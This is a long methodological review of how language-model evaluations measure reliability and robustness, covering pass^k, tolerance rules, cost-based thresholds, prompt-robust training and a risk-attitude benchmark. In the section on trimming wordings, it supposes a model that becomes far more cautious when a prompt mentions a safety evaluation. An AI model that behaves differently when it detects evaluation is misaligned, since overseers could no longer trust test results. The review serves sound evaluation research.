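The top five models in Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. If a model were 97% accurate and its runs failed independently, it would get all 16 runs in a family right about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The observed average is higher because failures cluster in the same families.

Suppose instead that the model always got 97% of the prompts right and always failed the other 3%. Its pass^4 would be 97%. If the failed prompts were scattered randomly over the families, its family score would be $0.97^4$, or about 89%. If they made up a few whole families, the score would be 97%. The top five models are closest to the case where the same prompts fail every time and are scattered across families.

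The table shows the same comparison for individual models. The third column assumes that all 16 runs fail independently. The fourth uses each model's measured pass^4 but assumes that failures are independent across the four prompts in a family.

| Model | Single try | All runs independent | Prompts independent | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
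| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the clustering of failures on particular prompts raises the expected score by about 29 points, and clustering within families adds only 3 more. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

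*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves in general that if the chance of success depends on some hidden condition shared by the runs, pass^k is at least as high as the single-run success rate raised to the power $k$. The paper recommends using the size of the gap between the two to detect runs that aren't independent. By this measure, the early agent results were also far from independent, since eight independent runs would all succeed only 2% of the time ($0.61^8$).

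Kelly and colleagues subtract the family score from the chance that at least one of the 16 runs is correct, and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points. They interpret the gap as a failure to use an ability consistently, because the leading models solved nearly every family at least once. But a model that always gets three prompts right and always fails the fourth also has a gap of 100 points for that family, even though its result on each prompt never changes.

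GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so its runs almost always agreed. It failed about 11 prompts nearly every time, and these account for most of its 7.6-point gap. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

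Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three prompts for 11. Thomas and Thomas would flag such a variant for inspection. Kelly and colleagues had already checked the family and found it sound, so the variant may just be harder. They estimate that errors of visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers.

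### How k and the tolerance change a comparison

Stricter rules usually widen the gaps between good models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the family score. But the order of the 18 models hardly changed. Two neighboring pairs swapped places, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is above 0.99.

Larger reversals are possible when failures cluster differently. Among the older models that Kelly and colleagues tested for reference, Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.7 points behind Gemini 3 Flash on a single try but had a higher family score, 32.9% compared with 31.7%.

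The choice of rule can change which model ranks higher. In a hypothetical comparison, model P has a 95% chance of getting any item right on any run, while model Q gets the same 90% of the items right every time and always fails the rest.

| Rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 90% |
| Both of 2 runs | 90.3% | 90% |
| All of 4 runs | 81% | 90% |
| All of 10 runs | 60% | 90% |
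| At least 9 of 10 runs | 91% | 90% |
| All of 20 runs | 36% | 90% |
| At least 18 of 20 runs | 92% | 90% |

If every run must be correct, P scores higher with one or two runs but lower with four. If only 90% of runs must be correct, P is ahead again. As the number of runs grows without limit, P's score approaches zero under the strict rule. Under the 90% rule it approaches 100%, because P's true success rate on every item is above 90%.

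Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, considered pass^k too restrictive and added a tolerance $\tau$, the share of the $k$ runs that must be correct. They call the result G-Pass@k. For one question it is

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_{\tau} = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\lceil \tau k \rceil$ is $\tau k$ rounded up. Each term is the chance that exactly $j$ of the $k$ chosen runs are correct. With $\tau = 1$ the formula gives pass^k, and with $\tau$ close to zero it gives pass@k.

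Each mathematics problem was run 48 times, with $k = 16$. The models are now old, but the effect of the tolerance is clear.

| Benchmark and model | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMathBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| LiveMathBench, Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| Hardest MATH-500 problems, QwQ-32B-Preview | 87.2% | 78.8% | 57.4% |
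| Hardest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 57.6% |

Here, a stricter rule turned Gemini's 16-point lead into a 2-point deficit and erased QwQ's 22-point lead. The gaps narrowed because the weaker model's successes were more repeatable. For most models in Humanity's First Exam, a stricter rule widened the gaps instead.

Liu and colleagues also average the score over tolerances from 0.5 to 1, which avoids choosing a single tolerance but gives a number that is hard to interpret. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) plots the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion $\tau$ of runs. Readers can see where two models' curves cross and pick the part of the plot that matters for their use.

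A 90% rule needs at least ten runs to differ from a rule that requires every run to be correct. Humanity's First Exam has four runs per prompt, so a 90% rule would still require all four to be correct. Over a family's 16 runs, it would allow one failure. That would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra, which usually fails a prompt on all four runs or on none. GPT-6.1 Sol has almost the same pass@4, at 97.8%, but occasional failures lower its family score to 79.1%, so the rule would probably help it more.

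How much a model reasons before answering can affect the ranking more than the choice of $k$. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's was 86.8%, the highest at that setting. But providers define "low" differently. Gemini 4 Neon used 787 reasoning tokens on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra used 14.

### What six correct answers can establish

A model that gets a prompt right six times out of six has a pass^4 of 100% for that prompt. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, but this doesn't show that the true success rate is 100%. A model with a success rate of 61% would get six in a row right about 5% of the time. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the success rate on one prompt is at least 99%.

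*Don't Pass@k* (2025) criticizes metrics of this kind because they often leave out uncertainty. It proposes a Bayesian alternative that combines the results with an assumption about which success rates were plausible beforehand. If all success rates were equally plausible, six correct answers out of six would give an estimated success rate of 87.5%.

Six runs are less of a problem for the benchmark average, because errors on individual prompts partly cancel. Kelly and colleagues calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole families, and the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's family score is ±4.3 points. Liu and colleagues recommend at least $3k$ runs, or 12 for $k = 4$, based on how much two models' scores fluctuated with fewer runs.

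Strict rules also magnify small grading errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and in an audit, another model judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong, or 0.3% of all runs, might be defensible. If such errors were spread randomly across runs, they would lower an otherwise perfect model's family score by almost 5 points. Refusals had a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

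### Deriving a threshold from the cost of failure

Researchers often pick a threshold without saying why. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran 41 data-science questions 100 times each on older OpenAI models. They call differences between runs significant if the standard deviation of the scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.3, but they give no reason for 0.3 where they define it. In their results, a value near 1 corresponds to an even split between success and failure. The threshold is much stricter than it looks, because if every answer were either perfect or worthless, a question would cross it once about 2.3% of its runs failed.

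One partial remedy is to report results at several thresholds. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) tests whether models exceed a tolerance of 0.05 on its measures, then repeats the tests at 0.01 and 0.10. This shows whether a conclusion depends on the threshold, but not which threshold a user should prefer.

A threshold can also follow from costs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads figures from documents and can either accept its own reading or send it to a person. Let $q$ be the chance that the reading is correct, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review, and $r_H$ the chance that an error remains after the review. Accepting the reading has an expected cost of $(1-q)L$, and reviewing it costs $c + r_H L$. Review is therefore cheaper when

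$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves an error 1% of the time. If an undetected error costs $100, the software should accept only readings that are at least 97% likely to be correct. The threshold falls to 79% if an error costs $10, and review is never worthwhile if an error costs $1. The same model could therefore be reliable enough for one field on a form but not for another.

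The same reasoning helps in choosing $k$. If every failure causes the same loss and the losses add up, the expected loss depends only on single-try accuracy. Model P would then be the better choice, although Q looks far more reliable on ten runs. Pass^k becomes relevant when one failure ruins the job, and $k$ should then be the number of steps that all have to succeed. For a 16-step job to succeed 97% of the time, each step needs a success rate of about 99.8% if the steps fail independently.

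Another advantage of Q, which neither calculation captures, is that its failures are repeatable, so a company could find the items it always fails and send them to a person. Kelly and colleagues have good reasons to want models to succeed at easy tasks every time, but they don't connect their choice of four runs and four prompts to the consequences of failure in any particular use.

### Checking a threshold on new data

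A threshold that works on the data used to choose it may have worked partly by luck. Chataigner and colleagues, for example, both tuned and judged their cutoffs for accepting paraphrases on the same kind of human labels. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents for companies, a threshold determines which cases an agent hands to a person. The study chooses this threshold on development cases, aiming for a success rate 5 points above the real target, then freezes it and tests it on 375 separate cases. With a target of 76%, the agent qualifies only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is at least 76%. The extra 5 points are barely enough, because an agent that really succeeded 81% of the time would typically have a lower limit of about 77% with this many cases.

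The outcome also depended heavily on the assumed success rate of the human reviewers. When the study lowered that rate from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to them rose by 23 percentage points. Of the 496 policies, 311 then met the target only by sending every case to a person.

Moving a threshold to a different kind of data is riskier still. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) studied software that labels texts in African languages when its confidence is high enough and leaves the rest to people. With one threshold for all languages, it labeled 16.8% of tweets in Tigrinya, a language the model had never seen, and only 37.6% of those labels were correct. In Oromo, also new to the model, it labeled 9.3% of tweets, and 33.8% of those labels were correct. Random guessing among the three possible labels would be right about a third of the time.

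Setting a separate threshold for each language, based on a few hundred examples, restored the intended 90% reliability, but people then had to handle 95.0% of the Tigrinya tweets and 96.8% of the Oromo ones. The original threshold depended on a link between confidence and accuracy that didn't exist in the new languages. A cutoff on a robustness score could fail in the same way if the score predicts failures on one kind of task but not on another.

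### How the choice of prompts affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They kept an original question, or seed, only if at least one of five models made at least one error in four runs. They then wrote four variants of each seed and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The scores therefore measure performance on simple questions that some model had already answered wrong, and scores on everyday simple questions would presumably be higher.

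The filter is weaker than it sounds. With five models and four runs each, a seed that every model answers correctly 98% of the time still has a 33% chance of producing at least one error. Some questions will have entered the benchmark because of a rare error and will look easy when anyone runs them again.

The selection of variants may also have favored some companies. Three of the seven models used to select variants came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the benchmark contains more questions that suit OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places. Kelly and colleagues note that 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. The questions therefore could not have been selected based on those 16 models' own errors, but they could have been selected based on errors those models share with older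 ones from the same company. Comparing scores on the questions that each company's older models failed would help show whether this happened.

In another filter, four people tried each seed without calculators or other tools, and the researchers dropped 64 of 315 families because fewer than three people succeeded. An audit for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and similar faults removed another 115 families. Finally, the researchers dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136. They chose a variant with a suspected fault if there was one, and otherwise a redundant one that models passed most often, which made the benchmark slightly harder.

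On the remaining seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the top models' 96% to 98% on all the prompts. The filter guarantees a score of at least 75%, so some of that 90.8% is luck. All four people answered correctly on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. People might also do poorly under a 16-run rule, though four people answering once each differs from one model answering four times. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat a question.

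The human filter seems to have had little effect on the models' results. When Kelly and colleagues kept only the 86 families whose seeds all four people had solved, the Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points, almost the same as before.

The variants raise a more basic problem with using the family score as a robustness metric. In one published family, the seed asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. The correct answers are all different, so the variants are new questions that test the same skill, not paraphrases. A model could fail one because it reacts badly to an irrelevant change, or because that question is harder. The family score can't distinguish between these causes, and the pass^4 of single prompts covers only variation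 between runs.

### Public and private prompts

Google published 28 of the families (112 prompts) and kept the other 108 families private so that developers can't train models on them. To choose the public families, Kelly and colleagues used an item response model like the one behind PromptEval, with an extra parameter for how sharply each prompt separates strong models from weak ones. They grouped the seeds by category and difficulty, then took the 20% in each group that separated models best.

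Kelly and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the public subset and the complete benchmark. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of public prompts with private ones, because the public prompts make up about a fifth of the complete benchmark. The models also differ greatly in ability, which makes similar rankings easy to obtain. Finally, they chose public prompts that separate models well, so the gaps between models may be wider on these prompts than on the private ones, even if the order is the same.

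The correlation also describes the benchmark only at its release. Once developers can train on the public prompts, public scores may rise while private scores stay the same. A better test would rank later models separately on the two sets. An industrial-agent competition did this in a later case, where judging the forecast required its own threshold.

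## Prompt-robust training: do robustness scores hold on unseen tasks and wordings?

A researcher can check whether a robustness score holds for new material by computing it on the tasks and wordings the model trained on, and then on new ones. Sadrieh did this for several methods of training models to ignore wording in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis submitted in July 2026. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, September 2026) used most of the same methods and data, so it is not an independent check on the thesis.

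Both studies trained four models. They adjusted all the weights of the two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

### Ten training runs and two tests

Each dataset came with several prompt templates, which people wrote for the public collection PromptSource. The thesis compares ten training runs for each model, three of which use a single template.

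| Method | How it uses the templates |
|---|---|
| Single template (three runs) | Uses only the first, second or third template of each dataset |
| All shuffled | Mixes all templates and examples at random |
| One at a time | Uses only one template in each batch of training examples |
| All in one batch | Puts every version of an example in the same batch |
| PPCL | Adds a penalty when the model's predictions differ between versions of an example |
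| CoIN | Trains the model to represent versions of one example alike and different examples differently |
| Prompt-TIES | Computes the weight changes each template calls for, drops the smallest, and averages only those that agree with the prevailing direction |
| Prompt-DARE | Does the same, but drops changes at random |

Sadrieh developed the last two after finding that templates often push the same weight in opposite directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates conflicted in this way for 57% of the weights.

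The two tests differ in what they hold out.

| | Familiar test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Same as in training, such as question answering, summarization and sentiment | New, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, or what a pronoun refers to |
| Templates | Same as in training | New |
| Examples | New | New |
| Datasets | 38 | 11 |

The main comparison leaves out ten of the 48 training datasets because each had fewer than three templates with the same expected answer.

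To measure robustness, Sadrieh scores each answer $s_{iw}$ from 0 to 1 by how closely its words match the reference answer, then takes the variance for each item across $W$ templates:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_w (s_{iw}-\bar s_i)^2$$

The metric averages $v_i$ over the items the model solves under at least one template, weighting each dataset equally. Lower is better. If every answer were either right or wrong, $v_i$ would be $p_i(1-p_i)$, the quantity that Brittlebench averages over all items.

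Leaving out items the model never solves ensures it gets no credit for failing consistently. But if training turns an item the model solved half the time into one it always gets wrong, that item drops out of the calculation and the score improves.

Sadrieh prefers this item-level metric to the gap between the best and worst template because the best template often varies from item to item. Averaging the scores over a whole dataset first removes, on average, 54% of the gap within items.

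### Did the order of the methods survive?

Sadrieh concludes that the order of the methods is "essentially preserved" between the two tests. The raw scores support this for two of the four models. The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated from the thesis's tables, between the ten runs' rankings on the familiar and unseen tests. The familiar test used only templates that share the same expected answer, so the second column limits the unseen test in the same way.

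| Model | Robustness, all unseen templates | Robustness, templates with the same expected answer | Average score, all unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

For Qwen3-8B, the robustness ranking of methods on familiar material barely predicts their robustness ranking on the full unseen test. The run with only the second template moved from ninth to first, and PPCL moved from third to last. The ranking by average score hardly changed, so performance rankings can carry over even when robustness rankings don't.

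One reason is that the ten runs of Qwen3-8B had very similar variances on the unseen test, from 0.029 to 0.036, so small errors could reorder them. Sadrieh also advises caution about this model because its output layer was left untrained. Another reason for caution is that PPCL on Qwen3-8B averaged 56.9 points in the thesis and 65.9 in the later paper. The paper's unseen test has three more templates, but they could explain at most about 3 points of the difference.

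On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE had the lowest variance, roughly half that of most other methods. This was the clearest result that held on both familiar and unseen material. The two methods had no consistent advantage on the larger models.

Even that result depends on how the answers are scored. Sadrieh also tried scoring the model by which answer in a list it assigned the highest probability. Compared with the average of the single-template runs, Prompt-TIES had 48% less variance on Llama 3.2 1B when the model wrote its own answers, but only 5% less when it chose from the list. On Qwen3-0.6B, the reduction shrank from 59% to 3%. Sadrieh argues that choosing from a list hides sensitivity to wording, since a model can still rank the right option first while its written answers change. That may be so, but it also means that the training changed how the models write answers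 much more than which answer they rank first.

The thesis reports one training run for each method and model, and its significance tests resample only the test examples. The 100 copies of BERT differed widely, so some of the smaller differences between methods would probably not hold up in a second run.

### Why familiar templates make training look better

A model trained on every test template can learn to respond to each one separately. Its answers will then agree across those templates, even if it hasn't learned to ignore wording in general. The next table shows how much each method changed the variance compared with the average of the three single-template runs.

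| Model | All shuffled, familiar | All shuffled, unseen | PPCL, familiar | PPCL, unseen | Prompt-TIES, familiar | Prompt-TIES, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −62% | −11% | −59% | −3% | −79% | −48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −76% | −14% | −77% | −38% | −77% | −28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −53% | −9% | −37% | +5% | −77% | −59% |
| Qwen3-8B | −32% | +3% | −40% | +9% | −29% | +6% |

Shuffling more templates into training removes a third to three-quarters of the variance on the familiar test, but at most 14% on unseen material. The familiar test overstates the benefit because the models trained this way have seen all of its templates, while the single-template models have seen only one. On the unseen test, every template is new to every model. Sadrieh also attributes most of the advantage on the familiar test to training on its templates.

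Gradually adding templates had the same effect. When Sadrieh increased the templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.3, the variance of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 58% on the familiar test and 23% on the unseen one. For Qwen3-0.6B, it fell by 52% and 7%.

Training on many templates helps somewhat on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik report the score under the worst template for each unseen dataset. For Llama 3.2 1B, these scores averaged 21.0 points after training on a single template and 36.3 after training on many templates, one at a time. Training five times as long on the single template raised the average only to 24.2, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. But the gap between the best and worst templates remained large after every training method, at 40% to 57% of the average score.

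Neither study can show whether new tasks or new templates caused most of the loss, because the unseen test changes both. Holding back a few templates from each training dataset would separate the two effects, because a model could then be tested on a familiar task in a new wording. As with PromptEval, the results would still apply only to wordings like those in the pool.

### When a training target improves but robustness doesn't

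PPCL and CoIN each train the model toward a measurable target meant to make it robust. PPCL's target is a low Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions under different templates, where zero means the predicted probabilities are identical. For Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on the familiar test, at 0.024, but on unseen material its divergence was 0.088, the highest among the methods that used several templates.

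The divergence also predicted robustness poorly on the unseen test. Among the methods that used several templates, its average correlation with the variance of the answers fell from 0.71 on the familiar test to 0.13 on the unseen one. Someone who validated divergence on familiar material as an easier substitute for the variance would have wrongly expected it to work on unseen material.

CoIN targets the similarity of the model's internal representations. It reached this target at the end of the answer, where the training applied it, but brought little or no improvement at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. Sadrieh therefore trained another version that applied the target at the end of the prompt. The measured separation between examples rose from 0.21 to 0.61 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 for Qwen3-0.6B, but robustness did not improve, and Qwen3-0.6B's average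 score fell by 4.4 points. Better separation at the end of the prompt had gone with higher scores across methods, but training for it directly did not produce higher scores.

### Does robustness to one kind of change predict robustness to another?

These studies varied only templates, so they don't show whether the trained models would also handle typos better. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how different kinds of change affect 26 reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favor the better ones.

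They started with pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. They changed the prompt in five ways, such as adding typos, quotation marks or an irrelevant web link, and the answers in another five, such as using synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating them into another language. For each pair, they converted the difference between the two answers' scores into the model's confidence that the better answer was better. They measured how much each change lowered this confidence, and divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops.

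If robustness were one general property, models that were robust to changes in prompts would also be robust to changes in answers. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two kinds of robustness in each domain. The intervals are approximate and assume that the calculation included all 26 models.

| Domain | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, refuse | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
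| Code | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Safety, accept | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.83 |
| Chat | 0.47 | 0.10 to 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | −0.01 to 0.67 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability generalizes between the two kinds of change, but how much depends on the domain. Quoting only the high figure of 0.90 would be misleading, because the correlation in mathematics was not statistically significant.

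The lower correlations may also be partly an artifact, because both drops start from the same confidence on the original pairs. If a model happens to be unusually confident on those pairs, both drops will look large. If the models' drops differed only because of chance errors, and those errors were independent and equally large in the original and the two changed measurements, the two drops would still have a correlation of about 0.5. Measuring each drop on a separate set of pairs would remove this problem.

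Grouping the changes by whether they affect the prompt or the answer may not be best either. In mathematics and code, longer answers and Markdown formatting affected the models in a similar pattern to prompt changes, while synonyms and translation formed a separate group. Chat showed no such clear groups. An average over many kinds of change can therefore hide a specific weakness, such as Qwen3-8B's trouble with quotation marks in Brittlebench.

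These weaknesses can be specific to a particular change or task. On chat, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in the better answer when the answers were in Markdown (an effect of −0.49) but much less confident when they were translated (0.55). FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 was exceptionally robust on code but vulnerable on safety.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their risk score predicts the results of training with a reward model. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on clean prompts and one in an environment with the same kinds of changes as in the audit. GPT-5 judged how often the second copy gave a better answer than the first. The correlation between a reward model's risk and this win rate was −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy, a simpler predictor, had a correlation of −0.261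 with the win rate, which was not statistically significant.

Comparing a new metric with a simpler one is good practice, but ten models chosen from two extremes are an easy test. If the score separated the two groups perfectly but ranked the models randomly within each group, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The training also used the same chat dataset and kinds of change as the audit. The result suggests the score is useful under those conditions, but not that it would predict the effect of a new kind of change.

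### Forecasting single answers from inside the model

Robustness scores describe a model's average behavior, but a user may want to know whether one particular answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict this from the model's internal computations.

One of their five tasks asks whether the price of an item falls between two bounds. To answer systematically, a model must check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. Researchers can locate where the model stores each of these intermediate results by copying part of its internal state from one question to another. If the answer changes as it should, that part of the state probably carries the result.

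The best-performing method, counterfactual simulation, uses this to check a new answer. Suppose the familiar questions give prices in dollars, and the model answers "no" to a new question with prices in lira. The method copies the relevant part of the model's internal state from the lira question into several dollar questions that the model answered correctly. If the model now answers "no" to those as well, it has probably solved the new question in its usual way, so its answer is more likely to be right. If it doesn't, something other than the usual computation may have produced the answer to the lira question.

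Huang and colleagues compared this with confidence scores, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, and with classifiers trained on internal states that may have no role in solving the task. They measured prediction quality by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

On familiar inputs, confidence scores did about as well as the causal methods, or slightly worse. On unfamiliar inputs, the causal methods clearly outperformed the existing methods, including confidence scores. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the existing methods. Testing only on familiar inputs would have shown little or no benefit from the causal methods.

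The method needs correct labels only for the familiar inputs, so it can be used before anyone has graded answers to the new ones. But it requires access to the model's internal state and at least a partial understanding of how the model solves the task. Most outside users of closed models lack that access, and for many open-ended tasks nobody knows the mechanism yet.

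## A benchmark of attitudes to risk: does stability in one test carry over to others?

Nearly all the metrics so far require a known right answer. A choice between a certain $8 and a coin toss for $20 has no right answer, but a model may still have a steady attitude to risk. In a November 2026 study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson and colleagues measured language models' attitudes to risk. They call a model stable if its attitude stays the same after small changes to the prompt, and consistent if it also stays the same after larger changes, such as who receives the money. An investor who tests a model with $1,000 before trusting it with a retirement fund is relying on consistency.

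### Finding the point where a model stops gambling

The model chooses between a certain number of tokens and the basic gamble, which offers a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. Tokens are an invented currency with no value outside the test. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is 10 tokens. The researchers offer 11 certain amounts, one at a time, and ask about each 50 times, for a total of 550 answers for one wording of the prompt.

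Models tend to gamble when the certain amount is small and take it when it is large. The certainty equivalent is the amount $x$ at which a model would choose each option half the time. To find it, the researchers fit a curve to the answers:

$$P(\text{certain amount}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}, \qquad \text{certainty equivalent} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

When offered a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens, a model might take a guaranteed 7 tokens instead in 20% of runs and a guaranteed 9 tokens in 80%. Its certainty equivalent is then 8. The model is risk-averse because it gives up 2 tokens of expected value to avoid the gamble. A certainty equivalent of 10 would make it risk-neutral, and a higher one risk-seeking.

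For stability across repeated runs, Mikaelson and colleagues report the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent. They estimate it by simulating 2,000 new sets of answers from the observed shares and refitting the curve to each. They use this in place of test-retest reliability and do not repeat the test itself. A model that shifts gradually from gambling to certainty as the offer rises gets a larger standard deviation, and so is rated less stable, than one that switches abruptly at the same point. People usually shift gradually, and the researchers suggest that an agent acting for a person might do well to do the same.

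The benchmark measures stability across wordings, which resembles parallel-forms reliability, by the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. The wordings include structural variants, which rewrite the prompt, and semantic variants, which add one sentence to it.

| Type | What changes | Example | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the odds are written | "5 in 10 times" for "50% chance" | 4 |
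| Structural | Layout of the options | A table or a block of code | 4 |
| Structural | Which instructions appear | Adding the goal of maximizing tokens | 4 |
| Structural | Tone | Legal language, or a drill sergeant's | 18 |
| Semantic | What other people choose | Most people take the gamble | 3 |
| Semantic | Who will see the answer | A financial advisor | 3 |
| Semantic | What the tokens are worth | They have no use | 9 |
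| Semantic | Purpose of the exercise | An AI safety evaluation | 6 |
| Semantic | The model's past choices | Gambling worked out well last time | 3 |
| Semantic | An irrelevant remark | It is a Tuesday | 6 |

Including the original prompt, each type has 31 versions. The study's text gives 31 for the semantic type but 37 for the structural type, six more than the study lists.

### Which models were stable

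Both measures are spreads, so larger values mean less stability. Claude Opus 5 had the largest values of the four frontier models in this test, so it was the least stable. The study calls it more stable, but this must be a mistake, because a later passage describes the other three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6) as near-perfectly stable. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was within 0.01 tokens of risk neutrality.

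Successive generations of OpenAI models became more stable and closer to risk neutral. Early models were closer to risk neutral when they saw both options together rather than separately, and when they wrote out their reasoning rather than giving only an answer.

The measurement repeats with very little spread, but it can still fail to tell models apart. In a later test with the same gamble, the offers rose one token at a time, and five of the nine models switched somewhere between 9 and 10 tokens. All five therefore had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50, so the test can't rank them.

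### Leaving out the most unusual fifth of the wordings

For the structural and semantic variants, the study reports the narrowest range that contains 80% of the certainty equivalents. It gives no reason for choosing 80% and doesn't tabulate the full ranges.

One good reason to trim is that a single badly written prompt could determine the full range, which also grows with the number of wordings. Another is that some of these wordings change the question. A model told that its tokens are useless, or that its goal is to maximize them, has a reason to choose differently.

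But trimming can hide what a robustness test is meant to find. The rule drops six of the 31 versions, and six versions describe the purpose of the exercise. Suppose a model's certainty equivalent falls to 4 under those six but is between 9.5 and 10 under the other 25. The full range is 6 tokens and the trimmed range is 0.5. A developer would want to know that the model becomes far more cautious when the prompt mentions a safety evaluation.

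The rule also selects wordings by the answers they produce, separately for each model, so two models may be compared on different wordings. And it lowers the range even when no wording is unusual. If certainty equivalents follow a bell curve, dropping six of 31 shrinks the range by roughly 40%. Reporting both ranges and naming the dropped variants would solve most of these problems. A stricter solution is to have people remove the wordings that change the question before any model answers them.

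### Larger stakes, other beneficiaries and realistic scenarios

The next tests changed details that might reasonably affect the models' choices. In one, the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. In another, nine models chose on behalf of themselves, a person or another AI system. Some tests linked the tokens to a consequence, such as more computing power or money for a person. Others replaced the bare gamble with one of 13 realistic scenarios, on topics such as medicine, farming and an AI system's own autonomy.

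The table covers five models. The risk premium is how far the certainty equivalent falls below the expected value. The last column counts the conditions, out of at most 21, in which the model's attitude clearly differed from its attitude to a bare gamble with similar numbers.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, for itself | Certainty equivalent, for a person | Risk premium, $10 to $10 million | Conditions that changed its attitude |
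|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 5% to 15% | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% to 24% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% to 8% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 5% to 15% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | Within 4% of zero throughout | 15 |

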